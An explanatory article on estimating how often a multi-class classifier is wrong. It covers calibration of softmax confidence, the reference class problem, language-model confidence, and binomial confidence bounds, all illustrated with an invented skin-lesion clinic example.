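# Estimating the probability that a multi-class classifier is wrong

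## The quantity to be estimated and who needs it

A multi-class classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list of three or more. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the classes might be melanoma, harmless mole and wart, and for vibration data from a gearbox, they might be "healthy" and several kinds of fault. Nearly all classifiers make some mistakes on real inputs, so anyone who relies on one has reason to ask how likely its answer is to be wrong. The probability depends on whether we consider, for example, all the lesions a clinic photographs or only those that resemble the present one in some respect.

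X denotes the input, Y its true class and Ŷ the class that the classifier predicts. Most classifiers choose Ŷ by computing class probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1, one per class, that add up to 1. If the class probabilities for a lesion are 0.70 for melanoma, 0.20 for mole and 0.10 for wart, the predicted class is melanoma and the top-class probability is 0.70. The confidence of a prediction is the number that the model assigns to it, here the top-class probability. Although the class probabilities add up to 1, predictions with confidence 0.70 are not necessarily right 70% of the time. Confidence is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the proportion of predictions that are right equals the confidence.

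Checking this requires a hold-out set, which is a set of cases whose true class is known and that the developers did not use to train or choose the model. A model tends to do better on the cases used to train or choose it than on new ones, so its errors on the training cases are a poor guide.

### A running example

In an invented example, a classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into several classes, and a clinic has a hold-out set of 2,000 photographs with biopsy results. The clinic divides them into three groups by the classifier's confidence.

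| Group | Cases | Mean confidence | Errors implied by the confidence | Errors made | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0.98 | 24 | 48 | 4% |
| B | 500 | 0.90 | 50 | 80 | 16% |
| C | 300 | 0.70 | 90 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 2,000 | 0.918 | 164 | 248 | 12.4% |

Group A has 1,200 cases with a mean confidence of 0.98, which implies an error rate of 2%, or 24 wrong answers. Over the whole set, the model's confidence implies an error rate of 8.2%, but its actual error rate is 12.4%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all cases in a group have the same confidence and that the shares in the last column are the true probabilities rather than estimates from a finite sample.

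### Three error probabilities and how they are related

The **overall error rate** is P(Y ≠ Ŷ), the probability that the predicted class differs from the true one for an input drawn at random from a stated source. For the invented clinic, it is 12.4%. The source is part of the definition because the same model will usually have a different overall error rate at a hospital with different patients.

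The **error rate at a given confidence** is P(Y ≠ Ŷ | C = c), where C is the model's confidence and c is one of its values. It is the share of wrong answers among the inputs to which the model gives confidence c. In the example, the error rate at confidence 0.70 is 40%. If the confidence were calibrated, it would be 30%.

The **per-input error probability** is P(Y ≠ Ŷ | X = x), the probability of error given everything in the input x. If the classifier always returns the same class ŷ(x) for the same input, this equals 1 − P(Y = ŷ(x) | X = x). The table has no column for it, and the clinic could not fill one in from its 2,000 biopsies.

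Averaging connects all three. By the law of total probability,

P(Y ≠ Ŷ) = E[ P(Y ≠ Ŷ | X) ] = E[ P(Y ≠ Ŷ | C) ],

where E is the average over inputs from the source. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026), a paper on learning theory, uses the first equality when it writes a classifier's expected loss as the mean of its "pointwise misclassification probability". The second equality can be checked against the table: group A holds 60% of the cases, B 25% and C 15%, and 0.60 × 4% + 0.25 × 16% + 0.15 × 40% = 12.4%. Since the model computes its confidence from the input, the error rate at confidence c is itself an average, taken over the per-input error probabilities of all inputs that receive confidence c.

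Averaging the error probabilities of individual inputs gives the overall error rate, but the individual probabilities cannot be recovered from the overall rate. For example, an overall rate of 12.4% at a clinic could mean that every photograph has a 12.4% chance of being misread, or that the classifier is certain to misread 12.4% of the photographs and certain to get the rest right.

The difference affects how many errors a recheck can find. Suppose a dermatologist has time to recheck 248 of the 2,000 photographs and makes no mistakes herself. In the clinic with uniform risk, any 248 photographs she selects will contain about 31 errors. In the clinic where the errors are certain, a perfect warning signal would let her find all 248. In the running example, she will find about 99 errors if she takes all 248 photographs from group C, where 40% of the answers are wrong.

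### What the probability is conditional on

For a patient whose photograph falls in group C, the estimated probability that the classifier is wrong about her lesion depends on which group of lesions is used. The error rate is 12.4% for all lesions at this clinic and 40% for those with confidence 0.70, and her lesion belongs to both groups. It also belongs to many others, such as lesions on forearms and lesions of patients over sixty, each with its own error rate.

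Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid illustrates it with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. One can look up the death rate among people who share Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the rate depends on which characteristics are chosen. Adding more characteristics does not solve the problem, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews medical cases in which valid predictive methods, using different risk factors, give the same patient very different risks.

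The error probability also depends on whether one conditions on a class. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) defines both a total error rate and an error rate for each true class, which is the probability of misclassifying a new object from that class. One can also condition on the predicted class. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a study at a dermatology department in North West England, followed the first three months of referrals that the skin-lesion classifier DERM assessed. DERM's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 95.3%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged lesions that were cancer, was 46.5%. The error probability was therefore 4.7% for cancerous lesions and 53.5% for flagged lesions, and neither figure is the overall error rate.

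Dawid points out that, with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, the outcome of a coin toss might become perfectly predictable, and the probability of heads given that detail would be 0 or 1. (He allows for quantum effects, and he suspects that nobody who speaks of the chance of heads has such detailed information in mind.) The same thing happens to a classifier's error probability whenever the input fixes the label. If each photograph determined what the lesion is, the per-input error probability would be 1 where the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 where it is right, and the 12.4% would be the share of photographs it gets wrong. Only a classifier that picks its answer partly at random can have an intermediate value here. *Structured Credal Learning* treats such a case, where the label is fixed and the error probability at x is the chance that the learner outputs the wrong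 class.

A photograph of skin may not determine the label, because two lesions might produce the same pixels and different biopsy results. For such an image, the per-input error probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Even the per-input quantity is therefore an average over a group, all the lesions that would yield the image x. A second image at higher magnification would split that group and change the number. Dawid describes a risk as relative to an information base. He adds that valid forecasts from richer information scatter around the valid forecasts from poorer information and average out to them. A better instrument would therefore not show the 40% for group C to be wrong, because 40% is the average of the probabilities that instrument would give for those lesions.

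The clinic cannot learn the per-input values for the photographs as they are from outcomes alone, according to an argument in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022). Imagine a world where the chance of rain is 1/2 every day, and another where rain is certain on half of the days, chosen at random in advance, and impossible on the rest. Nobody could use weather records to tell the two worlds apart, because each day happens only once. Likewise, the 300 photographs in group C may each have a 40% chance of error, or the classifier may be certain to get 40% of such photographs wrong and the rest right. In either case, fresh samples of 300 would contain about 120 errors, with the same variation between samples.

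Exact class probabilities are known only in artificial settings. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) is a benchmark that provides them for every input, so that its users can score a prediction against those probabilities instead of against one sampled outcome. No method scored this way can exceed the best attainable accuracy, but a method can exceed it by luck when scored against single outcomes, which are all a clinic has.

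Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist ("there are no such things!") and holds that one should judge forecasts by comparing them with actual outcomes in suitably chosen groups. Roth and colleagues agree that nobody can know individual probabilities, but they show that people can still argue about them productively. Suppose two models give clearly different error probabilities for many of the same photographs. Then one can collect a large group of photographs for which the models also predict different average error rates, and measure the actual rate. At least one model must be wrong. Its owner corrects it on that group, which lowers its squared error, and the comparison is repeated until the two models nearly agree on almost all inputs. The procedure guarantees only this level of agreement. Both models may still be far from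 the truth, and they may still differ on a small share of inputs. Roth and colleagues suggest giving those cases to a panel of experts.

An estimate for a single input is therefore useful, as long as we treat it as a claim about a group of inputs that can be tested against labelled data. For example, we can test the claim that the classifier is wrong on 30% of the photographs in group C, and the data in the table show that it is false.

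### Risk assessment means the overall rate

The insurance industry is particularly interested in these numbers, and some of the work on them comes from there. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, a collaboration between the University of Oxford and the reinsurer Munich Re, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) called the task of computing a model's failure probability "risk assessment". They studied models that predict a number, such as the health of a battery or the dose of a medicine. Such a model fails when the true value lies outside a set interval around the prediction, for example when a dose is off by more than 10%.

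Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues at Stanford University, Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler applied the name and the task to classifiers in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024). They formally define the quantity to be estimated as P(Y ≠ Ŷ(X)), with X random, which is the overall error rate. A few lines earlier in the introduction, they describe it as the probability that the model misclassifies "a sample", which a reader could easily take to mean one particular photograph.

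Their procedures compute a number for each input, either a corrected confidence or a level derived from conformal prediction, a technique that builds sets of classes that contain the true class at a guaranteed rate. But they then average these numbers over a representative set of inputs and grade each method by the gap between that average and the share of errors they count. A method that returned 12.4% for every lesion at the invented clinic would get a perfect grade. Dawid gives a parallel example from weather forecasting. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces 50% every evening matches the overall frequency as well as one who always knows whether it will rain.

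Ghandwani and colleagues state plainly that their measure targets the marginal probability, which is averaged over all inputs, so it would be wrong to quote their estimate to a patient as the risk for her own lesion. Singh and colleagues point to a similar mistake with JAW, an earlier regression method whose developers treated a guarantee that holds on average over inputs as though it held for each input.

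Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a condition under which the average is useful. Forecasts are calibrated, in his broad sense, if their sum over a set of events equals the number of those events that occur. Such forecasts give the number of events that will occur but don't identify them, which is enough for planning when every event in the set matters equally. He proves that if forecasts are calibrated within each set of events with the same stakes, the total gain or loss can be calculated in advance. An operator who loses the same amount with each error therefore needs only the overall error rate and the number of inputs. If some errors cause much larger losses than others, the operator needs a rate for each kind.

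### What users do with the number

Ghandwani and colleagues motivate the task with melanoma detection and fault detection in offshore wind farms. In both cases, the user wants to prepare for errors.

A clinic can prepare for errors with measures such as second readings, follow-up appointments and money set aside for claims. If the invented clinic handles 10,000 photographs a year and relies on the model's own confidence, it will prepare for 820 errors but get about 1,240. Because of the 420 errors it did not expect, some healthy patients will receive treatment they did not need and, worse, some patients with melanoma will go untreated for the time being. England is already making decisions of this sort. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has conditionally recommended DERM for three years while researchers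 gather further evidence on whether it works and is worth its cost.

With wind turbines, the damage from a wrong classification is mostly financial. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) puts operation and maintenance at about a quarter of the lifetime cost of a wind farm on land and a third at sea, where the logistics are harder. A false alarm sends a crew out unnecessarily, and a missed fault means losing the chance to repair a part before it fails.

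These two errors rarely cost the same, and the ratio between their costs can decide which classifier to buy. In a machine-maintenance example from *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), one fault detector had a lower expected cost than another only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a missed stretch of faulty operation. An overall error rate counts both errors equally, so it cannot settle this choice, but the operator can use it to plan for the total number of errors.

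Ghandwani and colleagues say that in safety-critical uses it is better to overestimate the error rate and be a little over-prepared. They call a method conservative if its estimate is not lower than the true rate. Their reasoning is sound for the clinic above, because an untreated melanoma is much worse than a spare appointment, and the clinic will have trouble finding 420 extra appointments at short notice.

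This preference has limits. As Singh and colleagues point out, an estimate of 100% is conservative for any model but useless for most. A user who acts on an estimate that is far too high will recheck cases unnecessarily or reject a classifier that would have helped. Classifiers themselves can be overcautious in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, a review, reports that a skin-cancer screening device called DermaSensor caught 95.5% of cancers in its pivotal trial but correctly cleared only 20.7% to 32.5% of benign lesions. Up to four in five of the harmless lesions that a clinician had found suspicious still went on to referral, which takes up specialists' time that the device could have saved.

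A good estimate is therefore close to the true rate and, if it is off, too high rather than too low. The invented clinic's 8.2% fails on both counts because it is 4.2 percentage points too low. The clinic used the most natural method, averaging the model's own confidence.

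## Why the model's top-class probability is not enough

The invented clinic underestimated its errors because the classifier's confidence was too high. In a neural network, that confidence comes from the last step of the calculation. Before this step the network has only a raw score for each class, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the probability of class k, out of K classes, as

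p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)],

where z_k is the logit of class k. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the logits for a lesion are 4 for melanoma, 2 for mole and 1 for wart. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the class probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If we double the logits to 8, 4 and 2, the top-class probability rises to 0.98. The predicted class is still melanoma, so doubling the logits doesn't change whether the prediction is correct, but the error probability implied by the top-class probability drops from 16% to 2%.

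If we doubled every logit for all 2,000 photographs in the clinic's hold-out set, the classifier would still make the same 248 errors, so we can't tell from the number of errors whether the logits are on the right scale. Their scale depends on how the developers trained the network.

### How training raises confidence

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy. For a single case, this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Doubling the logits for the lesion above reduces the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 if the lesion is a melanoma, but increases it from 2.17 to 4.02 if it is a mole.

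On new cases, overly large logits raise the average loss because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If many photographs have logits 4, 2 and 1, and 84% of them show melanomas, 11% moles and 4% warts, as the class probabilities imply, the average loss is 0.52. Doubling the logits would raise it to 0.73. More generally, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the class probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite.

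But a large network can learn to classify nearly all of its training cases correctly, leaving hardly any mistakes to penalise. If it classifies every training case correctly, scaling up its logits always reduces the training loss. For a melanoma with the logits above, doubling them reduces the loss from 0.17 to 0.02, and doubling them again reduces it to 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep increasing the logits even though no training prediction changes.

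Guo and colleagues saw the consequences in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After 250 passes through the training data, they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and both the error rate and the loss on test images fell sharply. The test loss then rose again while the test error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it picked the right class more often.

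They also found that calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They don't claim to have shown that any of these differences causes worse calibration. The weight decay result does fit the explanation above, since the penalty makes it harder for the logits to grow.

### How training lowers confidence

Some training methods can instead make the network's confidence too low. Label smoothing, for example, lowers the true class's target probability from 1 to a slightly smaller value. With three classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the true class and 0.033 for each of the others. The loss is lowest at these probabilities, so pushing the logits further apart would increase it. If the network then classifies 99% of similar new photographs correctly, a confidence of 0.93 is too low.

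*DisTaC* (2025), a study of how to merge several trained models into one, tests how label smoothing affects the calibration of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Without label smoothing, the model was strongly overconfident on average across eight image tasks. It was well calibrated with a smoothing strength of 0.01 and underconfident with 0.1.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they compared families of models. Most were slightly overconfident on ordinary test images. The exception, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident and was the only family trained with label smoothing. They argue that smoothing only shifts a model's confidence. After they rescaled the logits using held-out images, the models trained without smoothing were the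 best calibrated.

Mixup can also make a model underconfident. It blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion, so the network often trains on targets such as 60% cat and 40% dog. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls quickly as the blending gets stronger, until it is below the model's accuracy.

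### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large group of ReLU networks, confidence rises when an input is unlike anything the network was trained on. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, and many image classifiers apply it after most of their layers.

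Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into regions, each with its own linear functions. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it.

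From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. If the rates for three classes are 2, 1 and 0.5 per unit of α, and we ignore the constants, the logits at α = 2 are 4, 2 and 1, and the top-class probability is 0.84. It rises to 0.98 at α = 4 and 0.99995 at α = 10. By the theorem, the top-class probability approaches 1 in this way for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same linear function (apart from the constants) within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

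Dividing all logits by a fixed number would not solve the problem, because inputs further from the data would still reach the same confidence. But the problem depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, the logits are built from terms that shrink with the distance to each training point, so all classes receive nearly equal probabilities far from the data. With three classes, the top-class probability there would be close to 0.33.

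The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot move indefinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that the same idea can still help to construct images that a model classifies with high confidence. The gearbox classifier is closer to the theorem's setting if its software does not limit the readings, since a failing machine may vibrate much more strongly than any machine in the training data. High confidence would then not be evidence that the diagnosis is right.

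### Measurements for image classifiers

Some of these mechanisms raise a model's confidence and others lower it, so only measurements can show whether a given model's confidence is too high or too low. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we group predictions by confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. For the invented clinic, it is 4.2 percentage points. Because the differences are absolute, we can't tell from this error whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

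Guo and colleagues measured the calibration error of networks that were state of the art in 2017, using six image datasets and four text datasets. It was typically between 4 and 10 percentage points. A 152-layer network had a calibration error of 5.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a 110-layer network had one of 16.5 points on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a small network of a much older design, was less accurate on CIFAR-100, but its calibration error was 4.9 points. For the text classifiers, the calibration error ranged from 8.0 points on newsgroup articles in 20 categories to 0.9 points on Reuters news, where the model was wrong only 3% of the time.

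These results suggested that calibration was getting worse as networks became more accurate. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Vision transformers and some other recent designs were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Among the vision transformers, though, a large model with an error rate of 11.8% had a higher calibration error (1.7 points) than a smaller one with an error rate of 19.4% (1.0 points).

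The amount of training data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one network initially trained on 1.3 million to 300 million images. Larger datasets made the network more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. They suspect that the network's design matters more.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images but had a calibration error of 9.4 points. An older vision transformer was right on 81.8%, with a calibration error of 3.8 points.

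If ConvNeXt's confidence is too low in every group, its average confidence is about 77%, which implies an error rate of 23%. The actual rate is 14%. A user who relied on the raw confidence would expect roughly 2,300 errors in 10,000 images and get about 1,400, so the estimate would be about two-thirds too high. Ghandwani and colleagues warn that raw class probabilities often underestimate the risk of failure, but for ConvNeXt on ImageNet they overestimate it, which is safer.

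Hekler and colleagues list network design, initial training data, and methods such as data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but they did not isolate which was responsible. The experiments with label smoothing and mixup make the training methods a plausible part of the explanation, as do the results in *OA-CutMix* (2026), which studies a method that pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Vision transformers trained this way had an average calibration error of 8.75 points, and a variant whose mixed labels match the image content more closely reduced it to 3.27.

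A clinic cannot assume that a model's calibration on ImageNet will carry over to the clinic's own classifier. Hekler and colleagues also adapted four models to four medical image datasets, including one of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven classes. ConvNeXt was much worse calibrated than the vision transformer on ImageNet, but on all the medical datasets, ConvNeXt and the older convolutional network ResNet were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

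### Models that match images to text

Many recent image classifiers have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, compares a photograph with a short description of each possible class, such as "a photo of a melanoma". To get class probabilities, CLIP computes a similarity between the image and each description, divides the similarities by a constant called the temperature, and applies softmax (*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, 2025).

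The similarities cannot exceed 1, so CLIP's confidence depends heavily on the temperature. If the similarities for three classes are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27 and the temperature is 0.01, the logits are 30, 28 and 27. The gaps between them are the same as between 4, 2 and 1, so the top-class probability is again 0.84. Halving the temperature would raise it to 0.98.

CLIP's own temperature seems to work fairly well. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, and *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 5.0 points on four difficult variants of ImageNet. But adapting the model can worsen its calibration. The same study tested methods that adjust CLIP to the unlabeled images it receives in use. One of them, TPS, increased average accuracy from 57% to 63% but also increased the calibration error to 28.5 points.

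A model can still be poorly calibrated after it is adapted with labelled examples. In *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026), such training made a model that chooses among candidate answers more accurate on photographs of textures and reduced its average loss from 2.70 to 1.93. Its calibration error barely changed, from 19 points to 20.

Some models' scores are not meant to be class probabilities. SigLIP resembles CLIP, but its training treats each pairing of an image and a description as a separate yes-or-no question, so a high score for one class does not require low scores for the others. Applying softmax makes the scores add up to 1, but *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of human postures, reports that the resulting values reflect how well each description fits the image and are harder to calibrate than CLIP's.

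### Language models as classifiers

A language model can also work as a classifier if the user gives it a text or an image and asks it to choose from a list of classes. Different ways of getting a confidence from it can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

For a language model, the closest equivalent to the top-class probability comes from its next-token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax to all of them. Suppose the next token is "melanoma" with probability 0.42, "mole" with 0.12 and "wart" with 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 is spread over tokens that name none of the classes. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum, 0.60, gives class probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

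This calculation depends on the wording as well as on the lesion. If the model might also answer "malignant melanoma", some of the probability for that class goes to the token "malignant", and the calculation leaves it out. Having the model answer with a single letter for each class avoids this, but the user still needs access to the token probabilities. Developers also often train language models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which can distort these probabilities. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that this training consistently makes calibration worse.

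Without access to token probabilities, a user can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the model chooses "melanoma" with probability 0.70 and answers with a single token, about seven out of ten answers will be "melanoma". The agreement rate is then a noisy estimate of the token probability, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points for ten answers. Agreement provides more information if the model writes out its reasoning before each answer, because the reasoning can differ from one attempt to the next. But the answers will still agree perfectly if the model makes the same mistake every time.

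Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the model draws a token. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the logits. A single-token answer that appears 84% of the time at temperature 1 will appear 98% of the time at temperature 0.5, although the model's first choice is no more likely to be right.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. The reply is generated text, so the stated confidence need not match the token probabilities from softmax. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models trained to follow instructions or to reason in text were systematically overconfident, with calibration errors above 25 points in most tests with images. Models trained to reason about images did better. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) found overconfidence in GPT-4V and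 two other models when they answered questions about corrupted images.

*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and several open models on a visual matching task and found that less accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and calibration error. We would expect this if all the models stated similar confidence regardless of their accuracy. For example, if two models always state 90% confidence, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, their calibration errors are 10 and 40 points. We could then learn very little from the stated confidence about which model to trust.

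Most of these tests involved answering questions rather than assigning inputs to a fixed list of classes, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested in 2025. The exact figures may therefore not apply to a language model that sorts skin lesions or insurance claims today. Even so, they are reason enough to check the model's stated confidence against labelled cases before using it as an error probability.

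### What the top-class probability is good for

Despite its faults, the top-class probability is convenient because the classifier already computes it, so using it requires no extra model, further training or labelled data.

The top-class probability can also be useful when its value is wrong, as long as correct predictions tend to receive higher confidence than incorrect ones. In the invented clinic, the confidence is too high in all three groups, but groups with higher error rates have lower confidence, so the dermatologist can start her rechecks with group C without knowing the exact error rates.

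Correcting the confidence values doesn't change how they rank the inputs, as long as the correction keeps higher values higher. Rescaling the logits can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes. For example, a photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a lower top-class probability than one with logits 4, 2.2 and −6 (0.84 against 0.86). Doubling all the logits gives the first photograph the higher probability (0.98 against 0.97).

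Accuracy can matter more than calibration when a user can send uncertain cases for review at a fixed cost. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate model with a better calibrated one from the same family in this setting. The more accurate model had a lower total cost as long as the user sent no more than 70% of cases for review.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the top-class probability as the standard baseline for predicting an image classifier's errors, and they cite earlier evaluations in which no other score computed from the logits consistently beat it. But they also point out that it barely responds to most small changes in the model's internal representation of an image. Just before the logits, one of their vision transformers represents each image as 768 numbers. For any given image, a small change to these numbers affects the top-class probability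 to first order along only one direction. Small changes in the 767 perpendicular directions have almost no effect.

A classifier can label two photographs as melanoma, both with a top-class probability of 0.98, even though one shows typical features of melanoma and the other shows very unusual ones. If the classifier is more likely to be wrong about the unusual one, a user who sees only the top-class probability can't tell.

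## Counting errors on labelled cases

A clinic can estimate its classifier's overall error rate by drawing a random sample of the photographs that the classifier will be used on, finding out the true class of each one, and dividing the number of wrong predictions by the number of photographs in the sample. This method doesn't use the classifier's confidence.

The sample has to match the photographs the classifier will be given in use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues call the overall error rate the "probability of misclassification per random input" and relate it to an operational profile, the distribution of inputs in actual use. Existing biopsy records can be a poor match because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious. The clinic should draw the photographs first and then get a diagnosis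 for every one, including those of lesions that look harmless.

We assume the invented clinic did this for its 2,000 photographs. Its 12.4%, which we have so far treated as the true error rate, is only an estimate, because another random 2,000 photographs would probably have contained slightly more or fewer than 248 errors.

### How far off the count can be

Let p be the true error rate, and give each photograph a score of 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance of the score is p − p² = p(1 − p). If the photographs are independent, their variances add up, and the number of errors in n photographs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of errors by n divides its variance by n², so the standard error of the estimated rate is

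SE = √[p(1 − p)/n].

With n = 2,000 and the estimate 0.124 in place of the unknown p, the standard error is 0.74 percentage points. The estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95% of samples, which gives an interval from 11.0% to 13.8%. The clinic would need 8,000 photographs to halve the interval's width.

This interval uses a normal approximation, which gets worse as errors become rarer. If the classifier makes no errors on ten photographs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the classifier could still get other photographs wrong.

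The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, uses the exact binomial probabilities instead. For an upper bound, we ask how high the true rate could be before a count as low as 248 becomes implausible. If the true rate were 13.0%, a sample of 2,000 would contain 248 errors or fewer about 22% of the time. At 13.7%, this probability is down to 5%, and that is the 95% upper bound. In general, for k errors in n cases, the upper bound U is the solution of

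Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end. For the clinic it runs from 11.0% to 13.9%, so with this many errors the approximation was fine.

The bound U falls below the true error rate only if the error count is so low that the chance of a count that low or lower was under 5%. This happens in at most 5% of samples, whatever the true rate. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, call intervals with this guarantee conservatively valid and show that a form of conformal prediction cannot replace them.

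The clinic should report both the estimate of 12.4% and the 95% upper bound of 13.7%. If it handles 10,000 photographs a year and wants to be prepared, it should plan for about 1,370 errors rather than 1,240.

### What zero errors can show

If the classifier makes no errors on the sample, only the term for i = 0 remains in the sum, and the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so

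U ≈ 3/n.

This is often called the rule of three. The table gives the rounded number of cases needed for a 95% upper bound at a given error rate, depending on how many errors are observed.

| Rate to support | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A classifier's true error rate must be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 cases without an error. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 74%.

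Sample size becomes a problem sooner when the user needs an error rate for each class. If the clinic's sample contains 30 warts and the classifier recognises all of them, the upper bound on the error rate for warts is still 9.5%. To support an error rate of 1 in 100 for each of seven classes, the clinic would need at least 300 cases of each. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of seven independent bounds is too low can be as high as 30%.

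### Cases that are not independent

The formulas above assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the 2,000 photographs show 200 patients, with ten photographs of each, and that errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The clinic has as much information as about 540 independent photographs would give it, and its interval widens to 9.6%–15.2%.

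Video is worse, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If 3,000 error-free frames come from 30 videos, and the classifier gets either all or none of the frames in a video right, they count as 30 cases. The upper bound is then 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Developers can use a single frame from each video, or keep all the frames and compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole videos or whole patients. They should also put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data, since otherwise the test cases are not really new to the model.

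### Repeated use of one test set

When a developer chooses the model with the lowest test error, that error tends to underestimate the model's true error rate. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the lesion classifier on the same 2,000 photographs, and all of them have a true error rate of 12.4%. If their test errors varied independently, the lowest would be about 11.0%, and the usual upper bound calculated from it would be 12.2%, which is still below the true rate. In practice the versions will make many of the same mistakes, so the bias will be smaller.

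A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of versions. With a 99.75% bound for each of the 20, the winner's upper bound rises to 13.1%. This works even if the versions make the same mistakes, but only if the developer fixed all 20 before seeing any test results. A developer who looks at the errors, changes the model and tests again can try far more than 20 versions without noticing. The safe course is to compare and revise models on one labelled set and keep another for a single final count.

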